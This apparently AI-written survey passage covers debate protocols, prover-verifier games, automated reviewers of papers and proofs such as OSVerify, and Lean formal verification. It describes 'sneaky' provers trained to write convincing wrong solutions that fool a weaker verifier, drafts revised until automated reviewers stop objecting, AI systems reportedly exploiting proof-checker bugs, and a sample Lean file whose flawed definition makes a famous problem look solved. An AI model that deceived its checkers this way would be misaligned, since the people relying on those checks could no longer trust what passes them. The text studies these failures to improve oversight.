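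*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of an argument that a person could check in full may be too long even for an AI system to write out. Debaters would therefore need to break arguments into steps. The judge sees only one branch of the argument, and the opponent has to choose the right one. In the debate about primes up to 1,000, Bob could choose the right half because he could count the primes in each.

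This can fail with a larger number. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. The debater divides the possible divisors between 1 and the number's square root into 100 ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no divisor. If the number is actually the product of two different primes, exactly one of the 100 claims is false. But if both primes are large enough, nobody knows a practical way to find out which one.

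In this case the opponent can also win with a quick test, like the one Easwaran discusses, which can show that the number isn't prime without revealing a divisor. Many arguments have no such test, and the opponent can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Suppose a judge can check one step of a 100-step argument that contains one false step, and the opponent can only guess which step is false. The judge then finds the error 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the judge checks a true step and the dishonest debater wins. The judge would have to check 50 steps to have an even chance of finding the error.

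Suppose that 30% of such arguments are correct and the rest each contain one false step. A judge who accepts an argument whenever the checked step is true will accept every correct argument (s = 1 in the acceptance formula) and 99% of the incorrect ones (f = 0.99). Only 30.2% of the accepted arguments are then correct, so the judge learns almost nothing from the debate.

If the judge instead rejected any long argument that the opponent insisted contained an error, the opponent could block every long argument, including correct ones. Journals face a milder version of this problem when a referee is still unconvinced by a proof but can't find a mistake in it.

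### Estimating instead of finding the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules under which the opponent doesn't have to find the false step. One system, the prover, breaks its main claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one the judge can check.

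In the 100-step argument, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99%. These estimates express the right amount of doubt without identifying the false step. If the judge treats the steps as independent, the chance that all 100 are true is only 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion.

To win, the prover has to show that one of these estimates is wrong, for example that 99% is too low for a particular step. It can't reliably pick a step on which it will win, because it can't tell the false step from the others either. It would need to find a pattern in the errors that the estimator missed. The estimator doesn't have to know whether each step is true, as long as no practical calculation can distinguish its estimates from the truth.

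In earlier versions of this kind of debate, a dishonest debater could use little computing power to make an argument that an honest opponent could refute only by solving an impossibly hard problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that under the new rules the honest side can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. When the honest debater is the prover, the proof assumes that the true answer has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the estimates change slightly.

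The 100-step argument isn't stable, even when every step is true. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 99% instead of 100%, the conclusion's probability drops from 100% to 37%, and an honest prover may have no practical way to show that the estimates are too low. At 99.99% per step, the conclusion would be about 99% likely, but the estimator would need a good reason to be that confident.

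The assumption is more plausible for some kinds of research than for others. If five independent experiments support a medical claim, a little more doubt about each of them changes the conclusion only slightly. An ordinary mathematical proof fails if any key step fails, so a long one is stable only if every key step is close to certain. The new rules can stop a dishonest prover from winning with an obfuscated argument, but they can also stop an honest mathematician from winning with a correct proof.

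## Training AI systems to write solutions that can be checked

An opponent in a debate is little help when an argument is so tangled that nobody can find the false step. Developers could try to prevent this by training AI systems to write arguments that a weaker reader can check.

### A prover and a verifier

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets this up as a game between two learning systems, a powerful but untrusted prover and a weaker but trusted verifier. Given a yes-or-no question, the prover sends a message and the verifier answers. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers yes, whether or not that is correct. Ideally, a helpful prover can get every true claim accepted (completeness, s = 1), and no prover can get a false one accepted (soundness, f = 0).

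In one example, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the sign's coordinates, and the verifier learned to look there. If the image had no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most similar patch, and the verifier rejected it. Anil and colleagues also froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages directly to convince it. The verifier remained reliable, whereas verifiers trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

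The verifier has to commit to a rule before the prover responds. The prover then does best by meeting that rule, so the verifier's best choice is a rule that only true claims can meet. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to its messages and use any information in them to recognise false claims. The prover then does best by sending messages that carry no information, a failure that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone". A reporting checklist such as CONSORT also fixes its rule in advance, but it doesn't ensure that only true claims pass, because authors can meet much of it just by writing the required statements.

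### The training loop

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models at OpenAI. The models solved school word problems with known numerical answers. The verifier was a small model, trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover.

In each round of training, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problems. The prover then trains in two roles, assigned at random. It is rewarded for solutions that the verifier scores highly, provided they are correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The next verifier trains partly on these solutions, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next. Both models restart from their original state each round, and only the verifier's examples change.

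The rewards are simple to write down. Let V be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at that problem in the same role. Let c be 1 if the final answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. If V is above zero, then:

helpful reward = c × V

sneaky reward = −c × V

If V is zero or below, the reward is −1 in both roles, so even a correct solution earns a helpful prover this penalty unless the verifier scores it above average. A solution that scores 0.6 above average earns a helpful prover 0.6 if it is correct and −0.6 if it is wrong. These rewards are reversed for a sneaky prover.

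### Checking solutions in 45 seconds

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover with a reward for correct answers alone. It became much better at solving the problems, but its solutions grew longer and included several methods for each problem. Eventually they became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

In the main experiment, 75 paid contractors gave 15,983 verdicts on solutions from different stages of both kinds of training. They had 45 seconds for each solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions.

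In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), training a model only for correctness made judges slower and less accurate at checking its solutions. They made nearly twice as many errors as they had on the starting model's solutions. Their performance dropped furthest on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

Over the rounds of checkability training, the human judges became faster and more accurate. By the end, they did as well on the helpful prover's solutions as on the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved more problems. The prover's training used no human judgements, so what made solutions easier for a small model to check also seems to have helped people.

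The incorrect solutions in the main experiment came from the helpful prover, whose reward discouraged mistakes, rather than from the sneaky prover. The results therefore don't show how well people resist solutions written to deceive them. The only evidence on that comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten judges had a minute for each solution. They caught most of the sneaky prover's errors, but their accuracy fell over successive rounds.

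Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because the judges saw the rounds in order over about a month and may have become practised or tired. Practice should have raised their accuracy, so it can't explain the fall, but fatigue could. GPT-4's scores for short portions of the solutions also suggest that the errors became harder to find. Over the rounds, the average portion became more valid while the worst stayed about as bad, so there were probably fewer flaws, with more convincing text around them.

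In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third, its arithmetic was correct, but it had calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and so made her father 75 instead of 45. A reader who checked only the multiplications would accept this solution.

The verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested it by training new sneaky provers against it, using three rewards and up to 8,000 steps for each. After the initial round, none of these provers beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to provers trained with two of the three rewards until the fourth round. Untested attacks might still have worked.

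### The cost in correctness

Training for checkability improved correctness only about half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two models' accuracy at 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax".

This loss of accuracy may outweigh the benefit of easier checking. Suppose judges make the wrong decision on 20% of the checkable model's solutions and 40% of the other model's, whether the solution is correct or not. With the checkable model, p = 0.6, s = 0.8 and f = 0.2, so 86% of accepted solutions are correct. With the other model, p = 0.8, s = 0.6 and f = 0.4, and the share is again 86%. The judges also accept 56% of solutions in both cases, so the extra checkability hasn't helped them, except perhaps by saving time.

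Checkability matters more on harder problems. If the checkable model is right 30% of the time and the other model 40%, then with the same judges, 63% of the checkable model's accepted solutions are correct, compared with 50% of the other model's.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the loss of accuracy was avoidable. One model could solve the problem in whatever way worked best, and a second could then make its working readable. Kim and Lee built this second model and rewarded it for keeping the solver's answer. In their test, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, while their version of Kirchner's method reached only 22.3%. That version had no room to reason before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee say may explain part of the gap.

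The translations were not tested on people. It is unclear what a translator should do when the solver is wrong, which happened 43% of the time in this test. If it keeps the solver's answer, it has to argue for a false conclusion, as the sneaky prover does. The reward discouraged the translator from making wrong answers especially convincing, but calculating that reward requires knowing which answers are wrong.

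Models developed since 2024 show the same tension, though less clearly. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of step-by-step reasoning from 12 open models. They gave the first part of each piece to much smaller models and measured how often those models then reached the right answer. The most accurate of the 12, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th on this measure. But Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the next most accurate, came first, and overall the more accurate models did only somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.39). Reward models scored reasoning almost no higher when it helped the smaller models.

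### Questions without an answer key

Kirchner's method uses an answer key both to label the verifier's examples and to check whether the prover did its assigned task, but research questions rarely have an answer key.

Even where an answer key exists, it covers only the final answer. A solution to a school maths problem counts as correct if it has the right number, however the prover reached it. That is tolerable in arithmetic, where a wrong method usually gives a wrong number. But when the task is to prove a given theorem, every attempt has the right conclusion, so both versions of Euclid's argument would count as correct. To use this training method on proofs, developers would again need referees to judge the steps.

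Without an answer key, a developer could reward the prover for the verifier's approval alone. Kirchner and colleagues tried this, although they still used the key to retrain the verifier after each round. In early rounds, the prover's accuracy on its training problems eventually fell below 20%, while its scores from the verifier kept rising. Retraining made most of the verifiers harder to exploit, but in the flawed pilot, human judges became no better at checking the solutions. If the verifier were also trained without the key, nothing in the training would depend on correctness.

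A developer could instead train on questions with known answers and hope the model keeps writing checkable solutions elsewhere. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this but trained on only one kind of problem. Results from Roytburg and colleagues give some idea of where it might work. On competition mathematics, the more a model's reasoning helped small models, the better a small model was at judging whether that reasoning was wrong. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length.

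They attribute the difference to missing knowledge. A small model can check a calculation from what is on the page, but not a fact about chemistry that it never learned. The same limit applies to people. In First Proof, ChatGPT dropped the word "almost" from a published theorem. However clear the layout, a referee would have had to know the theorem or look it up to notice.

A program can check some claims without an answer key. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes Self-Proving Models, a method in which a hand-written verifier checks each answer by putting questions to the model. The verifier must be sound against every prover, so people can rely on its acceptance of an answer without trusting the model. But the method requires someone who knows how to write the verifier, and no existing program can decide whether a conclusion about a new treatment, for example, follows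 from the evidence.

### Easy for whom?

The size of the verifier affected what the prover learned to write. When the verifier was as large as the prover, solutions were often correct but hard for people to follow. When the verifier was a tenth of the usual size, the prover wrote sentences such as "Let us explain about some useful concepts" and gave a person's age in dollars. Kirchner and colleagues say that poorly chosen training settings may have contributed to both failures.

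Even a suitable small verifier may reward detail an expert doesn't need. The starting model solved the problem about Shawna's father in two sentences. After five rounds of checkability training, the prover used nine, including one to introduce a calculation of Aliya's age, which the question had already given. Someone with 45 seconds for a school problem has time to read the extra sentences. Similar additions to a 50-page proof would give a referee far more to read, and First Proof's referees already complained about excessive detail on routine points.

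Current models' proofs often contain excess detail. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models on 382 competition problems, using only solutions that had passed a check for correctness and completeness. To measure conciseness, they had a model shorten each proof as far as it could without changing the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times longer than necessary. It often restated the goal, explained steps at great length and repeated the result at the end.

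Asking models for shorter proofs made the proofs shorter but less reliable. A mild request lowered the typical model's share of correct and complete solutions by 5.5 percentage points, and a strong one by 10.9 points, because models left out important steps or asserted them without proof. An expert would usually prefer a proof that is brief on routine steps and detailed on the key step, but using a small verifier or making a general request for brevity doesn't direct models to write that way.

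We don't know how much any of this would help an expert. Kirchner's judges were hurried contractors, Roytburg and colleagues used no human readers, and language models did most of the scoring for Petrov and colleagues.

### Clear writing as a surface cue

A clear argument is easier to check, but readers may also take its clarity as a reason not to check it. Petrov and colleagues found that models which fail to solve a problem often write an elegant but incorrect proof. When the comparison included incorrect and incomplete solutions, the five most accurate models' ratings for qualities such as simplicity and conciseness fell in 18 of 20 cases, while the other eight models' ratings rose in 26 of 32. Leaving out the hard part of a proof is an easy way to make it readable, and the less accurate models were rated highly for arguments that were simple because they were wrong.

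Verifiers, too, can rely on style instead of checking the mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues tried another reward, which always penalised a helpful prover for a wrong answer and a sneaky one for a right answer. The two roles developed different styles that even a very small model could tell apart. A verifier could then score well by recognising the style, which may be why its resistance to new attacks did not steadily improve.

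With the reward they preferred, the styles also diverged in early rounds, but by the last round a small model could do little better than guess which role had produced a solution. The verifier could no longer rely on style, which increased its incentive to check the content. Human readers outside the training, however, may mostly see clear solutions from helpful models. If so, they will learn that clear solutions are usually correct, and will find it harder to catch one that is clear but incorrect.

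Someone could exploit this with few resources. The sneaky prover was trained only against a small model, yet its errors apparently became harder for people to find too. Researchers could make tests of human review more realistic by using the same method to produce errors, then planting those that survive several rounds of checking.

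## Automated reviewers of papers and proofs

Even a clearly written argument has to be checked, and a language model can read every page without getting tired. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) mentions that AAAI, a large AI conference, added machine-written reviews to its human ones for 2026. Such reviews can catch what people miss only if the model checks the argument instead of reacting to how the paper reads.

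### Breaking the logic and leaving the rhetoric

Dycke and Gurevych tested this by damaging the reasoning in published papers while changing as little else as possible. They describe a paper's research logic as a hierarchy in which a method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support a finding, the paper's claimed contribution. The paper is sound only if every link holds. Anything else that makes it seem interesting or plausible, such as the authors' credibility, is rhetoric.

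They took 133 papers accepted at leading AI and language-technology conferences and had GPT-4o-mini map each paper's research logic, then break a step in it. Some edits overstated the finding, for example by turning a correlation into a cause. Others added to the conclusion a result that no experiment had produced, or weakened a result until it no longer supported the conclusion. In one paper, the model changed a claim to outperform certain earlier systems to a claim to outperform "all existing models". The model also adjusted related passages so that the edited papers still read smoothly.

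Reviews might change after any edit, so Dycke and Gurevych also made harmless versions of the same papers. These switched between active and passive sentences or British and American spelling, contained small language mistakes, or had a different layout. In total, Dycke and Gurevych made 391 damaged versions and 540 harmless ones.

Twelve automated reviewers then read the originals and the altered versions. Most were general models with a reviewing prompt, and the most capable of these was GPT-4.1. Dycke and Gurevych measured how many of a review's comments concerned the research logic, what share of all its comments were positive, and what score it gave. None of the twelve reacted significantly more to broken logic than to harmless edits on any of these measures. Dycke and Gurevych also constructed artificial reviews that mentioned the planted fault and lowered the score. These differed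 clearly on all three measures, so the test could have detected a reviewer that noticed the faults.

The harmless edits did change the reviews. The points a reviewer made about the original and about a harmlessly edited version overlapped by only 27% to 57%, depending on the reviewer. That much noise could hide a small reaction to the broken logic, but it is not evidence that the reviewers are reliable.

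No human reviewers read the damaged papers, and they might also have let some of the edits pass. Three researchers who checked a sample thought that about 90% of the edits made the paper unsound, but they agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. The models are now old, and nobody had told them to look for errors. Even noticing a fault may not be enough, since automated reviewers can raise a serious concern about a paper and still recommend accepting it.

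### Asking for the error

Xi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 was poor at finding flaws when asked to review a paper, but better when asked to find errors. In their own benchmark, they therefore ask models for the error directly.

The researchers started from papers accepted at a 2025 machine learning conference. Either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 5 identified a paper's central claims and planted errors that undermined them. They then discarded every error that the same model rated too easy or could find by itself, which left 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT 5's. The final set had 713 altered papers, each with one planted error. Human annotators checked 58 of the errors and agreed that 57 were genuine.

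Five models read the finished papers and listed up to ten suspicious passages per paper, with the most suspicious first. GPT 5 did best, listing the error in 39.1% of papers and ranking it first in 9.0%. The other models listed the error in 19.8% to 35.2% of papers. Somebody who checked every passage GPT 5 listed would still miss the error in about six papers out of ten.

These errors are harder than average by design, so the models would presumably do better on ordinary mistakes. The filtering is also a mild form of optimisation against a reviewer. Errors that got past one model were hard for the others too. DeepSeek's model found 39% of the errors that got past Gemini's filter and 28% of those that got past GPT 5's much stricter filter. GPT 5 may have written subtler errors to begin with, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

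### Mistakes that authors really made

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could find 91 known errors in 83 real papers. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported were correct. Across eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors again.

A later checker built on GPT-5 looks far more precise. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), human experts examined 316 possible mistakes it had flagged in published AI papers and confirmed 263 (83%). The newer model explains some of the difference, but the scoring probably does too. Son and colleagues compared the models' reports with a list of known errors, whereas the experts could confirm any real slip in a formula, calculation, figure or table.

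Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but the papers had been published by leading conferences and journals, so the checker found mistakes that human reviewers had missed or not bothered to report. The 83% figure does not measure how many serious errors the checker overlooked.

*Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* reports a survey of reviewers and chairs who had worked with such tools. In it, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns a human would struggle to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. These are opinions, not measured error rates, but they suggest that human and machine reviewers miss somewhat different things.

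### One agent proposes, another decides

A reviewer that objected to every line would catch every error, but its false alarms would make it useless. OSVerify, the system presented in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), tries to search thoroughly without this problem by using different agents to find errors and to screen out false alarms.

The first agent, the proposer, looks for possible errors. It examines the whole solution, then each half, then usually each quarter, always with the full text as context. The second agent, the validator, receives one proposed error at a time and decides 16 times whether it is not real, minor, or substantial enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify rejects the solution if the share of "substantial" verdicts on any one error reaches a set threshold.

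The design assumes that confirming an error is easier than discovering it. One of the competition problems in the tests concerns a large rectangle divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. One solution included the false claim that every cut must then run all the way across. A reader could easily overlook the error, but once somebody questions the claim, a single drawing is enough to confirm it. If the top half of a square is one rectangle and the bottom half is two squares side by side, the vertical cut between the two squares stops halfway up, where only two of the rectangles have a corner.

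Expert annotators with PhD-level training had marked that solution as valid. Nie and colleagues re-examined all 200 solutions in the set and changed five of the 42 "valid" labels to "invalid", and a human expert confirmed each change. If they found every labelling mistake, the annotators had accepted five of 163 invalid solutions, a false acceptance rate of about 3%. This rate is low, and it is one of the few measurements of how often experts accept a bad proof.

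Nie and colleagues also compared the two tasks using the same model on solutions to First Proof problems. When they paired a bad item with a good one at random, the model ranked the pair correctly 68% of the time if the items were whole solutions and 90% of the time if they were proposed errors. However, another language model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which proposed errors were substantial, so the 90% figure partly measures agreement between models.

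### How much it filters

Nie and colleagues score a reviewer by the share of invalid solutions it rejects while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. In the acceptance formula, this means keeping s at 0.95 or above and making f as low as possible. The measure suits a search for new results, where correct solutions are rare and rejecting one is worse than having an expert spend an afternoon checking an invalid one.

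The First Proof test used 94 solutions to the problems in the first two batches. Human graders judged 35 of them valid and 59 invalid. The researchers chose gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak open model from 2025, as the reviewer to imitate a situation in which the reviewer can't reliably solve the problems itself.

With 35 valid solutions, the 5% limit allows one wrongful rejection, since two would be 5.7%. If each method that rejects anything uses up that allowance, the results are as follows:

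| Method | Invalid solutions rejected | Solutions left for experts | Share of those that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgement of the whole solution | 0% | 94 | 37% |
| Vote among 16 such judgements | 35.9% | 72 | 47% |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 59 | 58% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 62.3% | 56 | 61% |

The researchers trained the validator in the last row to tell substantial errors from minor or imaginary ones. It rejects about 37 of the 59 invalid solutions, so 22 get through along with 34 valid ones. Valid solutions make up 61% of those 56, up from 37% before any review. The experts have 38 fewer solutions to read, but about two in five of the remaining ones are still wrong.

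The zero in the first row is slightly misleading. A single judgement rejects more than 5% of valid solutions, so it can stay within the limit only by passing everything. With a limit of 10%, OSVerify still rejects the most invalid solutions, but its lead is smaller, at 60.8% compared with 48.8% for voting and 43.3% for a single judgement.

Adding more votes helps little. Going from 16 judgements to 64 left the rejection rate from voting on this set at about 36%. A model that overlooks an error on one reading will often overlook it on the next, so repeated votes also have the problem of shared weaknesses.

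Valid solutions may be much rarer on open research problems than in this test. If only 5% of solutions were valid and the trained system kept the same error rates, about 12% of the solutions it passed would be correct. Experts would then read about eight solutions for each correct one instead of 20, but most of the solutions the system passed would still be wrong.

Results in practice may well be somewhat worse, because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection threshold using the same solutions on which they report the results. They also had only 35 valid solutions. A reviewer that actually rejects 10% of valid solutions would reject at most one of 35 about 12% of the time, so staying within the limit could be luck.

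They did run one test with a threshold set on separate solutions, using problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and two of 50 valid ones, while voting rejected no invalid solutions. But all the valid solutions were official ones from the competition archive, and language models wrote all the invalid ones. A reviewer could have done well partly by recognising machine-written text, much as some of Kirchner's verifiers learned to recognise style. Models wrote every solution in the set with the rectangle problem. OSVerify rejected 84.7% of the invalid solutions in that set and voting rejected 69.2%, so style probably doesn't explain all of OSVerify's advantage.

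### Eleven preprints and a stubborn error

For real papers, the researchers switched to stronger models. They had OSVerify review eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. OSVerify reported a nontrivial mistake in every one, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions held after revision.

Another case concerns the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and twelve rounds of AI checks had found nothing wrong with an early draft of an AI-assisted proof, but OSVerify found an error. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, adds that OSVerify suggested fixes for the three places the error affected, and that it was running on GPT-5.6 Sol, while the earlier checks included the newer GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that the search procedure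 mattered more than the strength of the model, although a thirteenth ordinary check might also have found the error by chance.

These reports all come from people close to the tool. Liu co-authored both the OSVerify paper and the Manin proof, and he acknowledges that his notes are biased towards his own work. Neither account names the experts who confirmed the eleven mistakes or gives the number of false alarms, so the share of reported mistakes that were real is unknown.

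Outsiders could check this without the team's cooperation, because OSVerify's code is public. The most convincing test would use papers with errors that the tester knows about but that were not public when the underlying model was trained. It would also need some sound papers, so that false alarms count against the tool.

### The 722 manuscripts

The eleven preprints appear to belong to a much larger release, since Liu cites the same OpenAI source for both. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). An unreleased model produced them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. About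 42% of the main results came with a formal proof that a computer can check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Accounts differ about who noticed the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit, while the later Infobae article credits outside experts.

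Greiffenhagen's interviewees reported spending eight to ten hours on each paper. At that rate, one referee would need three or four years of full-time work to read all 722 manuscripts once, and no single person could referee all the fields involved. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts related to his speciality, number theory. Infobae reports that only seven seemed relevant to him, and that just one was formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

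If the eleven preprints were a random sample of the manuscripts, finding a mistake in all eleven would suggest that at least three quarters of the rest have one too. They weren't a random sample, because each claimed to solve a central problem, and such papers may be longer and harder than the others. But the result still raises a difficulty for using OSVerify as a filter here. If most of the manuscripts contain a real mistake but most of their main results are right, a useful filter would have to distinguish mistakes an expert could repair from those an expert couldn't. First Proof's referees had to make that distinction when they chose between minor revisions, major revisions and rejection.

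A general warning from an automated reviewer is even less useful. *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы* (24 Канал, 2026) reports that Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check one of the best-known results. The model's response described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. That verdict may be right, but it doesn't help a referee find the error. By contrast, a report that a particular sign is wrong on a particular line takes minutes to confirm.

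### Writing for the machine reviewer

Authors can run an automated reviewer on their own drafts as often as they like. This helps a lot when they fix the errors it finds. But a journal that runs the same tool on the finished paper will learn little, because the paper has already passed that test.

Liu describes an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture from representation theory. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error, which GPT-6 Pro fixed. ChatGPT and Codex reviewed the new version three more times and raised no objections, but OSVerify found another error, which invalidated the proof. Related models had written and checked the text until they raised no more objections, and it still contained a serious error even though nobody was trying to deceive a reviewer.

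The same thing can happen to OSVerify. Nie and colleagues paired it with a system that solves mathematical problems, so that OSVerify's verdicts guided the search for a solution. Together they proved three open statements, and human experts confirmed the proofs after OSVerify passed them. Nie and colleagues don't report how many other solutions OSVerify passed and the experts rejected. The rates in the table don't show this either, because they come from solutions written without access to OSVerify.

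The trained version let through 38% of invalid solutions. If a system kept writing new invalid solutions and OSVerify judged each one independently, the probability that at least one passed would be 76% after three attempts and 91% after five. These figures are only a rough guide, because real revisions are not independent and some would fix the error. Others might only move it to a part of the argument that the proposer reads less critically.

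Training would put more pressure on the reviewer than revising does. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model trained on a fixed judge's verdicts soon learned to exploit the judge. OSVerify is harder to exploit because every part of a solution has to pass separately. But its instructions are public, and they include sensible exceptions. The proposer should not flag omitted routine algebra or well-known theorems cited without proof, but it should flag an important step that the author wrongly calls obvious. Many solutions in First Proof failed at such steps, so the review depends heavily on whether the model can tell a standard result from one that only sounds standard.

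General-purpose reviewers are probably easier to exploit. Dycke and Gurevych found that harmless rewording changed the reviews a good deal. An author could therefore expect a better review, without improving the research, by wording the same paper several ways and submitting the version that scored best.

An editor can protect against some of this by using a reviewer that the author could not consult. Switching to a different model may not be enough, because the errors that survived GPT 5's filter were also hard for the other models. The Manin proof suggests that a reviewer that searches differently adds more than another similar reviewer.

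An error that a person can verify is still good evidence against a proof, however the author prepared the text. But if the author revised the text until an automated reviewer stopped objecting, the lack of objections is weaker evidence that the proof is correct. To measure how much weaker, researchers could plant errors in sound proofs, have a model revise both the flawed and the sound versions until OSVerify passes them, and then give the results to expert referees who know where the errors were planted.

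## Formal proofs and the statements they certify

An author can revise a proof until an automated reviewer stops objecting and still have a serious error in it. It is much harder to get a flawed proof past a proof assistant, which is software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Most of the formal proofs that AI companies and their mathematicians announced in 2026 use a proof assistant called Lean.

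### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. Suppose a file defines a whole number as even if it equals 2k for some whole number k, and states that the sum of two even numbers is even. The proof takes two even numbers, 2j and 2k, and must show that 2j + 2k is double some whole number. It uses j + k as that number, and cites a rule of arithmetic to show that 2(j + k) = 2j + 2k. A small program called the kernel checks that j + k is a whole number, that the rule exists, and that it gives exactly this equation.

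Hardly anyone writes a long proof by hand at this level of detail. Authors use tactics, which are programs that search for the missing steps, and increasingly they use language models. Mistakes by either do no harm, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Course notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel as "untrusted search".

Persuasive writing makes no difference, because the kernel checks only the formal proof, not the author's explanations. In Lean, Weber would have had to prove the key step in his argument about primes, which is impossible because the step is false. A Lean proof also can't rest on an invented or misquoted theorem, as some of ChatGPT's proofs did in First Proof, because it can use only theorems in its file or imported libraries, exactly as stated. Anyone can rerun the check without trusting the author, so formal proofs come close to Easwaran's ideal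 of transferability.

In the acceptance formula, f is therefore close to zero for invalid proofs, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts with little risk that Lean will accept a bad one. But s is low, because Lean can't accept a correct proof until someone has translated it into Lean's language.

Authors can compile unfinished work by writing the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so someone has to confirm that no placeholder or extra axiom remains. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference*, from the non-profit that develops Lean, explains that the two blue ticks beside a proved theorem rule out placeholders and honest bugs in tactics. But the ticks are meaningful only if the imported libraries were written honestly and the formal statement means what the reader thinks it means.

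The kernel can have bugs too. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) cite a report that AI systems may exploit such bugs. Checking the same proof with several independently written kernels makes an exploit less likely to succeed.

### A famous problem solved by a bad definition

A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Nobody knows whether an odd perfect number exists. Here is how an AI system might claim to have settled the question:

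```
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  1 < n ∧ (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) = n

theorem no_odd_perfect_numbers (n : ℕ) (h : Odd n) : ¬ IsPerfect n
```

The first two lines define a perfect number as a whole number above 1 that equals the sum of its divisors. The last line says that no odd number is perfect. The proof is short. For any whole number n above 1, both 1 and n divide n, so the divisors add up to at least n + 1, which is more than n. The kernel would correctly accept this proof.

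The definition mistakenly uses "divisors", which in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, includes n itself. It should have used "properDivisors". Under the definition as written, no number, odd or even, is perfect. A reader could discover this by trying 6, whose divisors add up to 12, but could study the proof closely and find nothing wrong with it.

Authors can also cause this problem on purpose. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can name a complicated statement "TheRiemannHypothesis", or redefine the whole numbers so that a theorem only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It recommends using Mathlib's statements of famous problems, which the library's maintainers have checked.

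Some mismatches come from Lean's conventions. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that amounts to asking for the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. There isn't one, because every n is n + 0. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a file that defines this number and proves things about it can still compile.

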